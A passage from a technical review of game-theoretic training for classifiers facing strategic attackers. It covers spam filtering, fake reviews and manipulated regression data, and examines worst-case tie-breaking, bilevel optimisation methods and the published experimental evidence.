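It is also doubtful that squared distance reflects how real attackers limit their changes. Brückner and Scheffer use it as an estimate but offer no evidence for it. It implies that a spammer would slightly adjust every feature the filter uses, in proportion to the filter's weight on that feature, rather than rewrite one phrase. The weight on squared distance, ρ, is just as important and also has to be set. In Brückner and Scheffer's experiment with the logistic loss, the average spam message gained 14.6 words and lost 17.6 when ρ was 4, but gained and lost fewer than one when ρ was 1,024.

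A modeller who thinks absolute costs are correct could add a small squared term just to break ties. In the example, adding 0.005 times the squared distance selects a point very close to (0, 0). But if the weights w change from (1, 1) to (0.99, 1.01), the best evasion moves to about (1, −0.97). The best evasion is unique at every w, but it is so sensitive to w that training may be almost as unstable as with the tie.

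### Fast solutions for squared losses

The spammer in the example wanted a score of −1 and paid for squared distance. Attackers of this kind also appear in least-squares prediction games, where the learner predicts a number y for each input x and the attacker wants the prediction to be z. For instance, a wine producer might alter measurements of a wine so that a model predicts a higher quality score. The learner's loss is (w·x′ − y)², and the attacker's cost is (w·x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖². The attacker's unique best response changes the prediction from w·x to

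(w·x + αz)/(1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ.

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target. The target counts for more when the penalty for changes is small or the learner's weights are large. In the spam example, w·x = 2, z = −1 and α = 2, so the average is 0, as before.

The learner can now choose w without solving a separate problem for the attacker. The remaining problem is still not convex, but researchers have found ways to reach its global optimum. Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding published the first in 2020. Their method narrows down the lowest achievable loss by repeatedly halving an interval. Each step solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that involves matrices and takes a lot of computation. In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021), Wang, Chen and colleagues report that the method needed about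 30 of these programs for each problem they tested. They proved that a single program of almost the same size is enough. They then reduced it to a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that takes less computation, and solved some problems more than 20,000 times faster than the halving method.

A change of variables made still larger problems practical. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, replaced w and α by

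w̃ = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

The squares of these new numbers add up to 1, and the prediction error is linear in them, so the learner solves a least-squares problem on a sphere. The point α̃ = 1 corresponds to infinitely large weights, at which the attacker would control the prediction completely. The method therefore assumes that some finite w is optimal. On sparse artificial data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, the new approach took 0.24 seconds and the cone program took 1,082 seconds.

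The newest algorithm, from Wei, Xu and colleagues' *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), also works on the sphere. It alternates between solving a linear system and rescaling the result to length 1. It does the time-consuming part of the linear algebra once and reuses it in every round. On an even sparser dataset of the same size, it took 0.68 seconds, compared with 1.35 for the best solver from 2022. With 90,000 examples, the older solver was faster, at 2.78 seconds against 8.97.

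This speed depends on the formula for the attacker's response. The formula requires a linear predictor, squared-error losses for both the learner and the attacker, and inputs that can take any value. A spammer who wants to get below a threshold doesn't have a squared-error loss, and a wine producer can't report a negative concentration.

### When both sides move at once

If the attacker doesn't see w before moving, it can't choose a best response to w, so the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer looked for conditions under which a prediction game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

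A game can have more than one equilibrium even if each player always has a single best response. In Brückner and colleagues' model, the second player stands for all senders, including legitimate ones. Suppose a newsletter publisher chooses between two formats while an email provider sets its filter to accept one of them. Each loses 1 if the choices match and 10 if they don't. Each player always has a single best response, but there are two equilibria, one for each format. If the publisher follows one equilibrium and the provider follows the other, both lose 10. Replacing 10 with 1,000 would leave both equilibria in place, so the loss from such a mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Brückner and colleagues argue that playing an equilibrium is rational only if there is no other.

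The theorem of Brückner and colleagues requires smooth convex losses, bounded convex sets of moves, and strongly convex penalties, such as squared distance, on both the learner's weights and the sender's changes. The two sides' losses must also have the same curvature at every score. Brückner and colleagues call this a crucial restriction, though a suitable pair of logistic losses satisfies it. The two penalties must also be strong enough together. If all messages count equally and the learner's penalty is (κ/2)‖w‖², the logistic version has a unique equilibrium whenever κρ ≥ 1. If the penalty on the sender's changes is weak, say ρ = 0.25, then κ ≥ 4 guarantees uniqueness. A smaller κ may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

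Each side's slope depends partly on the other side's move. Strong penalties rule out a second equilibrium by making a player's own move affect its slope more than the opponent's move does. The proof of an earlier theorem, which Brückner and Scheffer published in 2009, had a mistake at this point. It split a matrix into two parts whose eigenvalues all had positive real parts and wrongly concluded that the sum must have the same property. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has an eigenvalue of −8. Kanzow found the error, and the 2012 theorem replaces the old one.

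Unlike the 2011 theorem, this one allows bounded features. Brückner and colleagues suggest simultaneous play for a learner that treats each attack as new training data and keeps updating its model. But against an attacker who can probe the filter first, the learner would give up the advantage of moving first. In the worked example with the squared cost, w = (1, 1) and the evasion (0, 0) form a Nash equilibrium if the learner has no penalty on its weights. Every w gives (0, 0) a score of 0, so the learner can't gain by changing w alone. A learner that moves first and expects the spammer to adjust can choose w = (0.9, 0.9), which lowers its loss from 0.69 to 0.66.

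### Attackers who make mistakes

The learner can also avoid choosing a tie-breaking rule by assuming that attackers respond imperfectly. A probability distribution over evasions then replaces S(w), and the learner minimises its average loss. It no longer has a guarantee against the most harmful evasion in the set.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, propose that each applicant responds optimally to a slightly wrong classifier. The applicant sees w plus a random error that has mean zero and is independent across applicants.

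They argue that exact best responses fit the evidence poorly. Applicants who respond exactly either move right up to the threshold or don't move at all, so scores should pile up at the threshold and leave a gap below it. A set of US credit scores from 2003 shows no such pattern, although lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores in New York's high school exit exams jumped at the cutoffs because teachers adjusted them during grading, and the jumps disappeared after reforms in 2012. Sharp responses seem to occur when people know the rule and have full control over the result.

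Random errors also smooth out the switch at the tie in the example with absolute costs. Suppose each spammer misjudges each weight by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. At w = (1, 1), half the spammers lower the first feature and half lower the second, so training on all of them favours neither weight. At w = (0.9, 1.1), about 92% lower the second feature. The proportion changes gradually with w, whereas spammers who made no errors would all switch at once.

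This smoothness also helps stable classifiers exist, meaning classifiers that don't change when retrained on the data they give rise to. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that when some applicants don't respond strategically, no stable classifier exists under exact best responses, but one does under noisy responses. Noisy responses also make the best acceptance thresholds less extreme, so qualified applicants have to spend less to be accepted. To use the model, a learner must know the applicants' costs and the size of their errors, which the paper proposes to estimate from information about individuals. But errors about w can break only isolated ties, not persistent ones such as those between messages that every filter scores alike.

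The logit rule handles both kinds of tie. An attacker who follows it picks option j with probability proportional to e^(λU_j), where U_j is the option's payoff and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks better options. Tied options are equally likely, and the probabilities change continuously with the learner's move. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) uses the rule in a security game and proves that the defender always has an optimal strategy, with no need for a tie-breaking convention.

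In the earlier two-route example, the pessimistic learner had no best choice because of the tie at w = 0.5. Against a logit attacker with λ = 10, the best choice is about w = 0.38, with an average loss of 2.69. With λ = 100, it is about w = 0.475, with a loss of 2.12. As the attacker becomes more reliable, the learner's best choice moves closer to the tie but never reaches it.

The learner has to estimate λ, and a wrong estimate can lead to a large loss. If it assumes that the attacker picks a route at random (λ = 0), it sets w = 1 and expects to lose 2.5. If the attacker instead always takes the better route, it will choose route 2 and the learner will lose 5. The results also depend on how the modeller lists the options. If a short text and a picture are equally good for the spammer, the logit rule gives each a probability of 1/2. If the list contains three versions of the picture that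 differ only in colour, the text's probability falls to 1/4, although the spammer has no new reason to prefer pictures.

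## How can a classifier be trained against the most harmful best evasion?

When the attacker has more than one best evasion, the learner has to solve the full pessimistic problem. Before it can compare classifiers, it must find the attacker's lowest possible cost for each one, and then the most harmful evasion that achieves that cost.

Brückner and Scheffer avoided much of this work by replacing the attacker's problem with the condition that the slope of the attacker's loss is zero. If the loss is convex, the slope is zero only at a minimum. Otherwise it can also be zero at a maximum, a saddle point or a minimum that isn't the lowest, and the learner may prepare for an evasion that the attacker would never choose.

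### Best responses as an inequality

The attacker's value function gives its lowest cost against each classifier:

φ(w) = min { f(w, x′) : x′ ∈ A(x) }.

(From here on, φ no longer stands for a feature map.) An evasion is a best response if it costs no more than this minimum, so

S(w) = { x′ ∈ A(x) : f(w, x′) − φ(w) ≤ 0 }.

The two-level value function gives the learner's loss under the pessimistic rule:

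φₚ(w) = max { F(w, x′) : x′ ∈ S(w) }.

In the example with the short text, the picture and the video, the lax filter has φ = 1 and φₚ = 10, and the strict filter has φ = 2 and φₚ = 5. The learner looks for the w that minimises φₚ. These definitions require only that a best response exists, even if it isn't unique or the costs aren't convex.

However, φ rarely has a formula, so evaluating it at a single w requires finding the global minimum of the attacker's problem. The inequality f − φ ≤ 0 also causes trouble for standard optimisation methods, which assume that some nearby points satisfy the constraints strictly. Since φ is the minimum of f, no evasion can satisfy this constraint strictly. Stein and Zemkoho note that the usual regularity condition therefore fails at every best response.

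### An attacker that controls a message generator

Benfield and colleagues (2024) built a training method on these two value functions. They wanted to keep representing each message by ones and zeros that record which words it contains, rather than move to a transformed feature space as Brückner and Scheffer had done. But gradient-based methods need continuous variables, so the attacker in their method chooses the settings of a program that generates messages instead of editing messages directly.

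Before the game starts, the program draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each word in each message. The attacker then chooses a cut-off β for each word, and a message contains the word if its r is above β. With β = 0.9, for example, about one message in ten contains the word. Since a word would appear or vanish abruptly as β passed r, Benfield and colleagues replace the jump by a smooth curve:

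t(r, α, β) = ½ (1 + tanh(α(r − β))).

tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1, so t rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply. With r = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the word's value t is 0.88 if α is 10 and almost exactly 1 if α is 100. The attacker's settings θ are one α and one β for each word, so with the 1,000 words in the experiments, the attacker controls 2,000 numbers, however many messages it sends.

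Both sides use logistic losses. A spam message with score s adds log(1 + e^s) to the attacker's loss and log(1 + e^(−s)) to the learner's loss, which also includes the loss on ordinary data. Unlike Brückner and Scheffer's attacker, this one incurs no penalty for changing its messages.

Benfield and colleagues prove that if an attacker who sends a single message has a best setting, at least one other setting is equally good. Changing α to −α and β to 2r − β leaves the product α(r − β) unchanged, so the word keeps its value. For instance, with r = 0.3, the settings α = 10, β = 0.5 and α = −10, β = 0.1 both give the word a value of 0.018.

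The same pair of settings shows that the attacker's cost is not convex, because the cost is higher halfway between them than at either one. At the halfway point, α is 0 and β is 0.3, which gives the word a value of 0.5. If it is the only word and its weight is 10, the attacker's cost is 5.01 there and 0.79 at both settings.

### From the theorem to an algorithm

Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper gives conditions that a locally optimal classifier must meet, meaning one whose pessimistic loss no small change of w can lower. Let θ be one of the most harmful best responses to w. Under the theorem's assumptions there is a number λ ≥ 0 such that

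∇_w F(w, θ) = 0 and ∇_θ F(w, θ) − λ ∇_θ f(w, θ) = 0.

The symbol ∇_w stands for the slopes with respect to the learner's weights, and ∇_θ for those with respect to the attacker's settings.

The theorem makes two assumptions besides a technical condition on S. Under the continuity assumption, the attacker still has a most harmful best response close to θ after any small change in w. This fails at the tie in the two-route example, where the most harmful best response is route 2 at w = 0.5 but route 1 at every w just below 0.5. Under the growth assumption, the attacker's cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from its nearest best response, both at w and at nearby classifiers.

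The equations don't guarantee that θ is a best response, so Benfield and colleagues add the condition that the attacker's own slopes are zero. They also write λ as ζ², so that it can't become negative. The full system is

∇_w F(w, θ) = 0,

∇_θ F(w, θ) − ζ² ∇_θ f(w, θ) = 0,

∇_θ f(w, θ) = 0.

With 1,000 words, the system has 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns. A system with more equations than unknowns may have no exact solution, so Benfield and colleagues use the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which looks for a point that minimizes the sum of squared errors. In each round, it replaces the equations with linear approximations around the current point and solves for a step. A damping term keeps the step short and ensures it can always be calculated. The program lowers the damping when progress slows, and stops when the sum of squares falls below 10⁻⁸ or after 1,000 rounds. Every run that Benfield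 and colleagues plotted reached the 10⁻⁸ tolerance.

An exact solution of the system is only guaranteed to be a stationary point. Under the theorem's assumptions, every local optimum satisfies the equations, but a solution may also be a saddle point, or a local optimum with a much higher loss than the global one. Benfield and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper on regression that algorithms for such non-convex problems usually find only stationary points.

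### Does this attacker have harmful ties?

Four difficulties follow from the formulas of the 2024 paper, although Benfield and colleagues don't discuss them there.

The two settings in the proof generate the same message, so the learner's loss is the same for both and the tie passes the constancy test. The proof also doesn't extend to several messages. If two messages have different random numbers r₁ and r₂ for the same word, the new cut-off would have to equal both 2r₁ − β and 2r₂ − β. In the experiments, the attacker generated a batch between 5% and 25% as large as the set of spam or fake reviews in the training data.

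Ties between different messages would also be harmless, because both logistic losses depend only on the score, and the learner's loss falls whenever the attacker's rises. The attacker also faces no conflict across a batch here, although in principle a setting that lowers one message's score could raise another's. If α is positive, raising β lowers a word's value in every message, so the attacker raises β for words with positive weights and lowers it for words with negative weights.

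With the losses used in the experiments, this attacker usually has no best response. The function tanh approaches −1 and 1 but never reaches them, and β has no upper or lower limit. If any word has a non-zero weight, the attacker can always do slightly better by moving β further, so S(w) is empty. If all the weights are zero, every message scores 0 and all settings are equally good for the attacker. They are also equally harmful to the learner, which loses 0.69 on each message.

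Limits on the settings would restore a best response. If β had to lie between 0 and 1 and α between 1 and 1,000, the attacker would set α to 1,000 for every word with a non-zero weight, and β to 1 or 0 depending on the sign of the weight. Almost all its messages would then contain every word the classifier treats as legitimate and none that it treats as suspicious.

The remaining problem is that the system of equations imposes a condition that maximising F over S(w) doesn't require. The last equation sets ∇_θ f to zero, so the one before it reduces to ∇_θ F = 0 for any value of ζ. The learner's loss must therefore be flat in every direction the attacker could move, including directions that would only hurt the attacker. In the earlier example with the squared cost, (0, 0) is the only best evasion against w = (1, 1) and therefore the most harmful one, but the slope of the learner's loss with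 respect to the message's two features is (−0.5, −0.5) there rather than zero.

Theorem 1 implies the same flatness, because the attacker's slopes are zero at any best response. The theorem is still true, but its growth assumption rules out the example with the squared cost and most other smooth costs without constraints. Near its minimum, such a cost rises at most like the square of the distance, so a move of 0.01 might add only 0.0001. Because the cost can't rise in proportion to the distance, the assumption can hold only if every setting close to θ is also a best response. In that case θ maximises the learner's loss over a neighbourhood, and the loss must be flat there.

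### What the algorithm can converge to

The algorithm can still reach its tolerance. The equations have an exact solution when α is 0 for every word with a non-zero weight and β is the average of that word's random numbers. Every message then contains exactly half of each such word, which is far from the attacker's best choice.

Points that only nearly solve the equations are easier to find. Each run starts with α = 1,000, which makes the curve t almost flat except very close to β. Suppose a word's weight is positive, r is 0.7 and β is 0.5. The word's value is practically 1, which is the worst possible for the attacker. The attacker could bring it down to almost 0 by raising β well above 0.7. But the slope of t with respect to β is smaller than 10⁻¹⁶⁹, so the attacker's equation already holds to within any practical tolerance.

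If most words are in this position, the program can converge while the attacker's messages stay close to where they started. The learner then trains mainly on the starting messages. This would fit what Benfield and colleagues found: the model is highly sensitive to the starting value of β, and it worked most consistently when that value imitated a sample of existing data. Their formula sets β for each word to the share of sampled messages that contain it. But β is roughly the share of messages without the word, so the formula should use one minus the share with the word, and it may contain a misprint.

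The trained filter can still be a good one. Additional examples that resemble spam can improve a filter, and this one did better than Brückner and Scheffer's on many of the later years of email and reviews. But the improvement can't come from training against the most harmful of several tied evasions, because this attacker has no such ties.

### Limits on how far the attacker can move

In both of Benfield and colleagues' 2025 papers, the attacker changes the data directly, so two settings can no longer stand for the same message. The paper on restricted data manipulation requires the new message to have a minimum cosine similarity to the original. It suggests estimating this minimum from pairs of original and altered messages, or trying several values if no such pairs are available. Brückner and Scheffer's method needs a strongly convex penalty, so it can't use cosine similarity.

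The restriction makes the attacker more realistic but doesn't guarantee that it has a best response. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so if the attacker may send x′, it may also send 2x′ or x′/2. Doubling a vector doubles its score. If some permitted vector has a negative score, the attacker can lower the score without limit by lengthening the vector. If every permitted vector has a positive score, the attacker can always lower the score by shortening the vector, but it can't reach 0. A best response exists only if the lowest score among the permitted directions is 0.

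Also fixing the vector's length would solve this problem, because the permitted set would then be closed and bounded. Any remaining ties would be harmless, since both losses still depend only on the score.

In the regression model, the attacker wants the prediction to equal a target z, while the true value is y. If the attacker can reach the target, all its best responses give the prediction z and the same learner's loss, (z − y)², so these ties are also harmless.

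Benfield and colleagues add multipliers for the constraints to the system of equations, so the slopes of the learner's loss no longer have to be zero when a similarity limit is binding. But a vector's length again causes a problem, because changing it doesn't affect the constraint. At a solution, the attacker's loss must therefore not change with the length either. That leaves two possible predictions for each altered item, 0 and its target z. The equation for the learner's loss rules out z unless z is 0 or equals the true value y, so an exact solution has to predict 0 for every altered item whose target differs from its true value. A solver that minimises the sum of squared errors can still return a useful predictor, but not because the predictor satisfies the conditions for an optimum.

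### Several equally harmful responses

The more general conditions of Dempe and colleagues allow for several equally harmful best responses. Suppose two messages always tie as the attacker's best response, and the learner loses 1 + w on one and 1 − w on the other. The pessimistic loss is 1 + |w|, which is lowest at w = 0. The two losses have slopes 1 and −1 there, so neither message alone satisfies the condition that the slope is zero, but the average of the two slopes does.

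One theorem of Dempe and colleagues uses weighted averages of this kind. If the learner has n parameters, the average may include up to n + 1 of the most harmful best responses. Theorem 1 of Benfield and colleagues uses only one, and its continuity assumption excludes the example. The conditions of Dempe and colleagues also require assumptions that prevent jumps in φₚ. Both papers' conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

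### Removing the value function

A scheme published by Bo Zeng, which Stein and Zemkoho describe, removes φ from the problem. The learner chooses a reference evasion z along with w, and prepares for the most harmful evasion that costs the attacker no more than z does:

minimise over w and z: max { F(w, x′) : f(w, x′) ≤ f(w, z) }.

Every best response costs the attacker no more than z does, so the maximum is never below φₚ(w). If z is itself a best response, the maximum equals φₚ(w). With the lax filter, choosing the video as the reference gives a loss of 40, whereas choosing the short text gives 10. Minimising over z therefore selects the short text or the picture and gives the pessimistic loss. The argument doesn't depend on convexity, and the problem has the same globally optimal classifiers as the original. But the inner maximum can still be hard to compute.

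Stein and Zemkoho, in their paper of August 2026, turn this maximum into a minimum. The idea is to let the attacker use any permitted evasion but charge it a price ω for each unit by which its cost exceeds the lowest possible cost:

max { F(w, x′) − ω (f(w, x′) − φ(w)) : x′ ∈ A(x) }.

Best responses incur no charge, so the result is at least φₚ(w) at any price. The table shows what happens with the lax filter.

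| Price ω | Short text | Large picture | Video | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | −20 | 10 |

When the multiplier is 0, the attacker ignores its own costs, as in the zero-sum problem. When it is 10 or more, the video no longer determines the maximum, which then equals the pessimistic loss. The learner can therefore minimise over the multiplier and the classifier together. Zeng removes the value function φ(w) by replacing it with the cost of a reference evasion. Stein and Zemkoho also add multipliers for the attacker's other constraints and use Wolfe duality, a classical result, to write everything as one ordinary optimisation problem.

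Stein and Zemkoho prove that this problem has the same globally optimal classifiers as the pessimistic one if the learner's loss is concave in the evasion, the attacker's cost and constraints are convex, and a fairly weak regularity condition holds. A local solution of the new problem is a local solution of the original one only under additional continuity conditions. They also give what they believe to be the first sufficient conditions for a local optimum of a pessimistic problem, but these apply only where the attacker has a single best response.

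The method requires a concave loss, which excludes the models of Benfield and colleagues because the logistic and squared-error losses are convex in the message. But a finite list of evasions meets the conditions if the attacker may choose among them at random, since both sides' average losses are then linear in the probabilities. A provider that can list the likely rewordings of a spam message could therefore use the method.

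Stein and Zemkoho tested their formulation on six small problems with known solutions, using a search that samples widely and then refines the result from 12 starting points. The search found the right decision for the leader in all six problems, compared with four when they applied it to a version of Zeng's formulation that replaces the inner maximum with slope conditions. The search can't confirm that a solution is global, and the test problems were far smaller than a filter with 1,000 weights. Even if everything is linear, the new problem is generally quadratic and non-convex.

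### When the pessimistic problem has no solution

Rewriting the pessimistic problem can't produce a solution if the problem has none. In the two-route example, the price needed to deter the attacker from route 2 is (1 + 4w)/(1 − 2w) for w below 0.5. It is 148 at w = 0.49 and 1,498 at w = 0.499, and it grows without limit as w approaches 0.5. Some methods avoid this by solving a slightly different problem that has a solution.

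Wiesemann and colleagues minimise a bound t on the learner's loss, subject to the condition that every evasion either causes a loss of at most t or is at least ε worse for the attacker than some reference evasion. Their algorithm checks a finite list of evasions and adds to it as needed. It can find approximate global solutions without assuming convexity if the attacker's options don't depend on the learner's parameters w, as is usual in models of evasion. But it has to solve non-convex problems to global optimality, which can take a long time. They also classify the computational complexity of several types of pessimistic problem.

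Another approach, by Cao and colleagues, fixes the penalty ω at a large value and adds smoothing terms so that gradient descent can be used. Stein and Zemkoho report that, under suitable conditions, the lowest loss in this approximate problem converges to that of the pessimistic problem as the penalty grows and the smoothing terms shrink. The result applies to the global minimum, which gradient descent may not find.

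Benchouk, Jolaoso and colleagues (2025), in *Scholtes relaxation method for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, require the attacker's problem to be convex and its constraints to leave some room. They replace the attacker's problem with slope conditions, under which each constraint must be binding or have a multiplier of zero, so the product of its multiplier and its slack is zero. The relaxation allows this product to be as large as a small number t, which the program gradually lowers towards zero. In the two-route example, this allows the attacker to take the worse route with a small probability.

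The next table applies the three approaches to the two-route example, leaving out the smoothing terms of Cao and colleagues.

| Approach | Setting | Chosen w | Bound on the learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required cost difference ε | 0.02 | 0.490 | 2.04 |
| Required cost difference ε | 0.002 | 0.499 | 2.004 |
| Fixed price ω | 100 | 0.485 | 2.06 |
| Fixed price ω | 1,000 | 0.4985 | 2.006 |
| Relaxation t | 0.01 | 0.439 | 2.47 |
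| Relaxation t | 0.0001 | 0.494 | 2.05 |

As the approximations become more accurate, w approaches 0.5, where the pessimistic loss is 5. Benchouk and colleagues prove that if the approximations' global solutions converge, their limit is a global solution of the slope-condition version of the pessimistic problem, and that the same holds for local solutions and stationary points. Stein and Zemkoho explain that the result for global solutions requires φₚ to be lower semicontinuous at the limit, which it isn't at w = 0.5. They warn that methods that approximate φₚ can easily end at a point that is optimal only for the optimistic problem, as w = 0.5 is here. A learner in this position should therefore deploy the classifier found at a small positive ε or t.

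## Has worst-case tie-breaking improved classifiers in experiments?

In several experiments, classifiers trained on pessimistic models did better than ordinary classifiers on spam and fake reviews from later years. But in most of these experiments, all the attacker's best evasions give the learner the same loss, so worst-case tie-breaking can't have caused the improvement.

### Spam filters in 2011

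Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of 75,496 to 169,612 emails each. They sorted each collection by date and kept the oldest 4,000 emails for training. From these they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, trained every method on them, and repeated this 20 times. They tuned each method by cross-validation, which uses only the training messages. They then split the later emails into 20 consecutive blocks and computed each filter's F1 score on each block. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks).

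Three of the seven methods were versions of their Stackelberg game, all with a logistic loss for the learner and a squared-distance penalty for the sender. In the zero-sum version, the sender's loss before the penalty is the negative of the learner's. In the linear version, the sender wants the lowest possible score, and in the logistic version it gains less and less from lowering a score that is already low. The table shows in how many of the 80 blocks the logistic version did significantly better or worse than each other method.

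| Compared with | Better | Worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 | 6 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
| Support vector machine trained on worst-case feature scaling | 30 | 18 | 32 |
| Nash equilibrium model | 16 | 14 | 50 |
| Zero-sum Stackelberg game | 48 | 9 | 23 |
| Linear Stackelberg game | 23 | 10 | 47 |

The logistic version clearly beat the two methods that ignore the attacker, but it was barely ahead of the Nash model, in which both sides move at once. Most methods did about equally well on a collection that covers only a few months of 2007, probably because the emails changed little in that time. On another collection, Brückner and Scheffer varied the number of training emails from 50 to 3,200, and the advantage of the game models shrank as the number grew.

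The result against the zero-sum game supports their view that a spammer's aims are not simply the opposite of the provider's, but it is not evidence for worst-case tie-breaking. By their uniqueness theorem, the linear and logistic senders each have a single best response in feature space, so an optimistic learner would have trained the same filters.

### Later years of emails and reviews

Benfield and colleagues evaluated their 2024 model on 68,338 emails and 3,185,845 Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories, some of them fake. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items in each collection and tested on the rest year by year.

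They replaced F1 with a score called P4. If TP is the number of spam messages blocked, TN the number of legitimate messages delivered, FP the number of legitimate messages blocked and FN the number of spam messages delivered, then

P4 = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)).

F1 ignores true negatives (legitimate emails that the filter delivers), so a useless filter can score well above 0. In one later split of the emails, spam made up between 20.7% and 39.4% of each year's test set. A filter that blocks everything would have an F1 score of 0.34 at the lower share and 0.57 at the higher one, although it is equally useless at both. Its P4 score would always be 0 because it delivers no legitimate mail.

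Benfield and colleagues tested seven proportions of attacker-generated data, from 5% to 25% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set, and compared the results with those of logistic regression and the 2011 model.

| Test years | Against logistic regression | Against the 2011 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from 2003 | Better | Better for at least one share each year |
| Reviews, 2004–2005 | Worse or equal | Worse for every share |
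| Reviews, 2006 | Better | Worse for every share |
| Reviews, 2007–2011 | Better | Equal or better for at least one share each year |
| Reviews, 2012–2014 | Better | Better for every share |

On emails up to 2001, the new model did no better than logistic regression and generally did worse. Benfield and colleagues expected this, since the generated messages were meant to resemble future spam rather than the spam of the time. Small shares worked best, usually 5% or 7.5%. The largest share, 25%, gave the worst results on emails in every year except 2003.

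"Better for at least one share" is a weak test. If all seven versions and the 2011 model were equally good, and their scores differed only by independent random noise, the best of the seven would still beat the 2011 model seven times out of eight. Over five independent years, it would win every year about half the time. A provider also has to choose a share before seeing next year's spam. Every share did better on the reviews from 2012 to 2014, which is stronger evidence.

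The starting point of the training program poses the same problem. Benfield and colleagues started it from five random samples of the emails, and the filters' performance varied between them. Performance also varied with the starting value of the multiplier ζ, with no clear pattern. They conclude that the model can predict an attacker's movements from certain starting points, and they recommend testing several. Unless the starting point is chosen using only data from before the test years, the reported scores will overstate how well the filter would have done in use.

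### Limiting the attacker's changes

In the 2024 model, the attacker can generate any message, and the learner treats all of them as spam. If the attacker's messages become identical to legitimate ones, the learner has to fit opposite labels to the same input. It may then block legitimate mail to stop spam that no one would send. Benfield and colleagues point out that perfect imitation is the goal when a program generates realistic images, but a spam email identical to a legitimate one no longer carries the spammer's message.

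Their restricted-manipulation model of October 2025 sets a minimum cosine similarity to prevent this. They tested it on the same two collections, though with reviews only up to 2012, and represented each text by 512 numbers from Google's language model BERT. They tried 12 settings, combining 1, 2, 5 or 10 altered messages with a minimum similarity of 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999.

Both of their models beat logistic regression in every test year on both collections. The 2011 model did worse than both on emails in every year except 2006, and struggled to beat logistic regression on reviews. Benfield and colleagues suggest that its weaker results come from measuring changes by Euclidean distance, since cosine similarity suits BERT vectors better. The restricted model did best on reviews. But Benfield and colleagues selected the best of the 12 settings separately for each test year, which a provider could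 not have done in advance.

Tests with fixed settings show a much smaller effect. Benfield and colleagues trained the restricted model from 100 random starting points and compared its median P4 scores with those of logistic regression. They report the Euclidean length of the list of differences, which was 0.0068 with one altered message and 0.0214 with ten. No single difference can be larger than this length, so no median differed from logistic regression by more than about 0.02. The differences also went both ways, with ten altered messages giving the best results in 2001 and 2006 but the worst in 2002 and 2003.

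Over the 100 starting points, the restricted model was much more consistent than the 2024 model. This makes it more practical, because a provider doesn't have to try as many starting points. But part of this consistency may come from how little the attacker can change, which leaves the filter close to the logistic regression weights it starts from. The comparison required a similarity of at least 0.999. That would rule out even the rewording "Your account is in danger!", which had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, although that example used shorter vectors.

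### Wines and houses

The September 2025 regression model also limits the attacker's changes. Without this limit, the owner of a house four kilometres from a station would claim to live next to it, which a surveyor would easily notice.

Benfield and colleagues tested the model on quality scores for 4,898 wines, with 11 measurements each, and on the prices of 414 houses, with six features each. They trained on 80% of the data and altered a tenth of the rest, about 98 wines and 8 houses. The simulated attackers aimed for the true value plus two standard deviations. Each attacker's minimum similarity was drawn at random between 0.8 and 1.

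The baselines were ordinary linear regression and a regression version of the 2011 model. The new model had the lowest mean squared error when trained with a minimum similarity of 0.95 and one altered example for wines or two for houses. For houses, between 13 and 23 altered examples worked about as well. With more, the error rose until it was roughly the same as for linear regression. Benfield and colleagues conclude that too many altered examples give the attacker too much influence.

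Their formula for the learner's loss makes that explanation doubtful. It adds the average loss over the altered examples to the average loss over the unaltered ones, so the altered examples have the same total weight however many there are. When only one wine is altered, it counts as much as the other 3,900 or so in the training data combined, and the result may depend heavily on which wine it is.

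The simulated attackers also didn't respond to the predictor under test. Their changes are calculated from a single initial set of weights. If these are the weights of ordinary linear regression, the attacks were designed for the baseline, and the new model could have done better just because it was different.

Benfield and colleagues also measured how far the attacker moved each feature during training, to find out which features are vulnerable. The attacker moved residual sugar most for wines and distance to the station most for houses. It moved chlorides little, which they take as a sign that a small change is enough to fool the predictor.

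Here ties affect the measured feature movements, but not the learner's loss. If two features have equal weights, the attacker can reach its target by changing either one or both, so which feature moves most depends on which best response the program happens to find. A feature may also move little because it hardly affects the prediction and so is of no use to the attacker.

### What could have caused the gains?

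The models differ in several ways at once, as the next table shows for the three classification models.

| | 2011 model | 2024 model | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Features of the training messages | Settings of a message generator | Vectors of up to 10 messages |
| Limit on changes | Penalty on squared distance | None | Minimum cosine similarity |
| How the program finds the classifier | Minimises the learner's loss, using an equation for the best response | Solves necessary conditions approximately | Solves necessary conditions with constraints approximately |
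| Tie-breaking rule | Worst case | Worst case | Worst case |
| Can ties change the learner's loss? | No | No | No |

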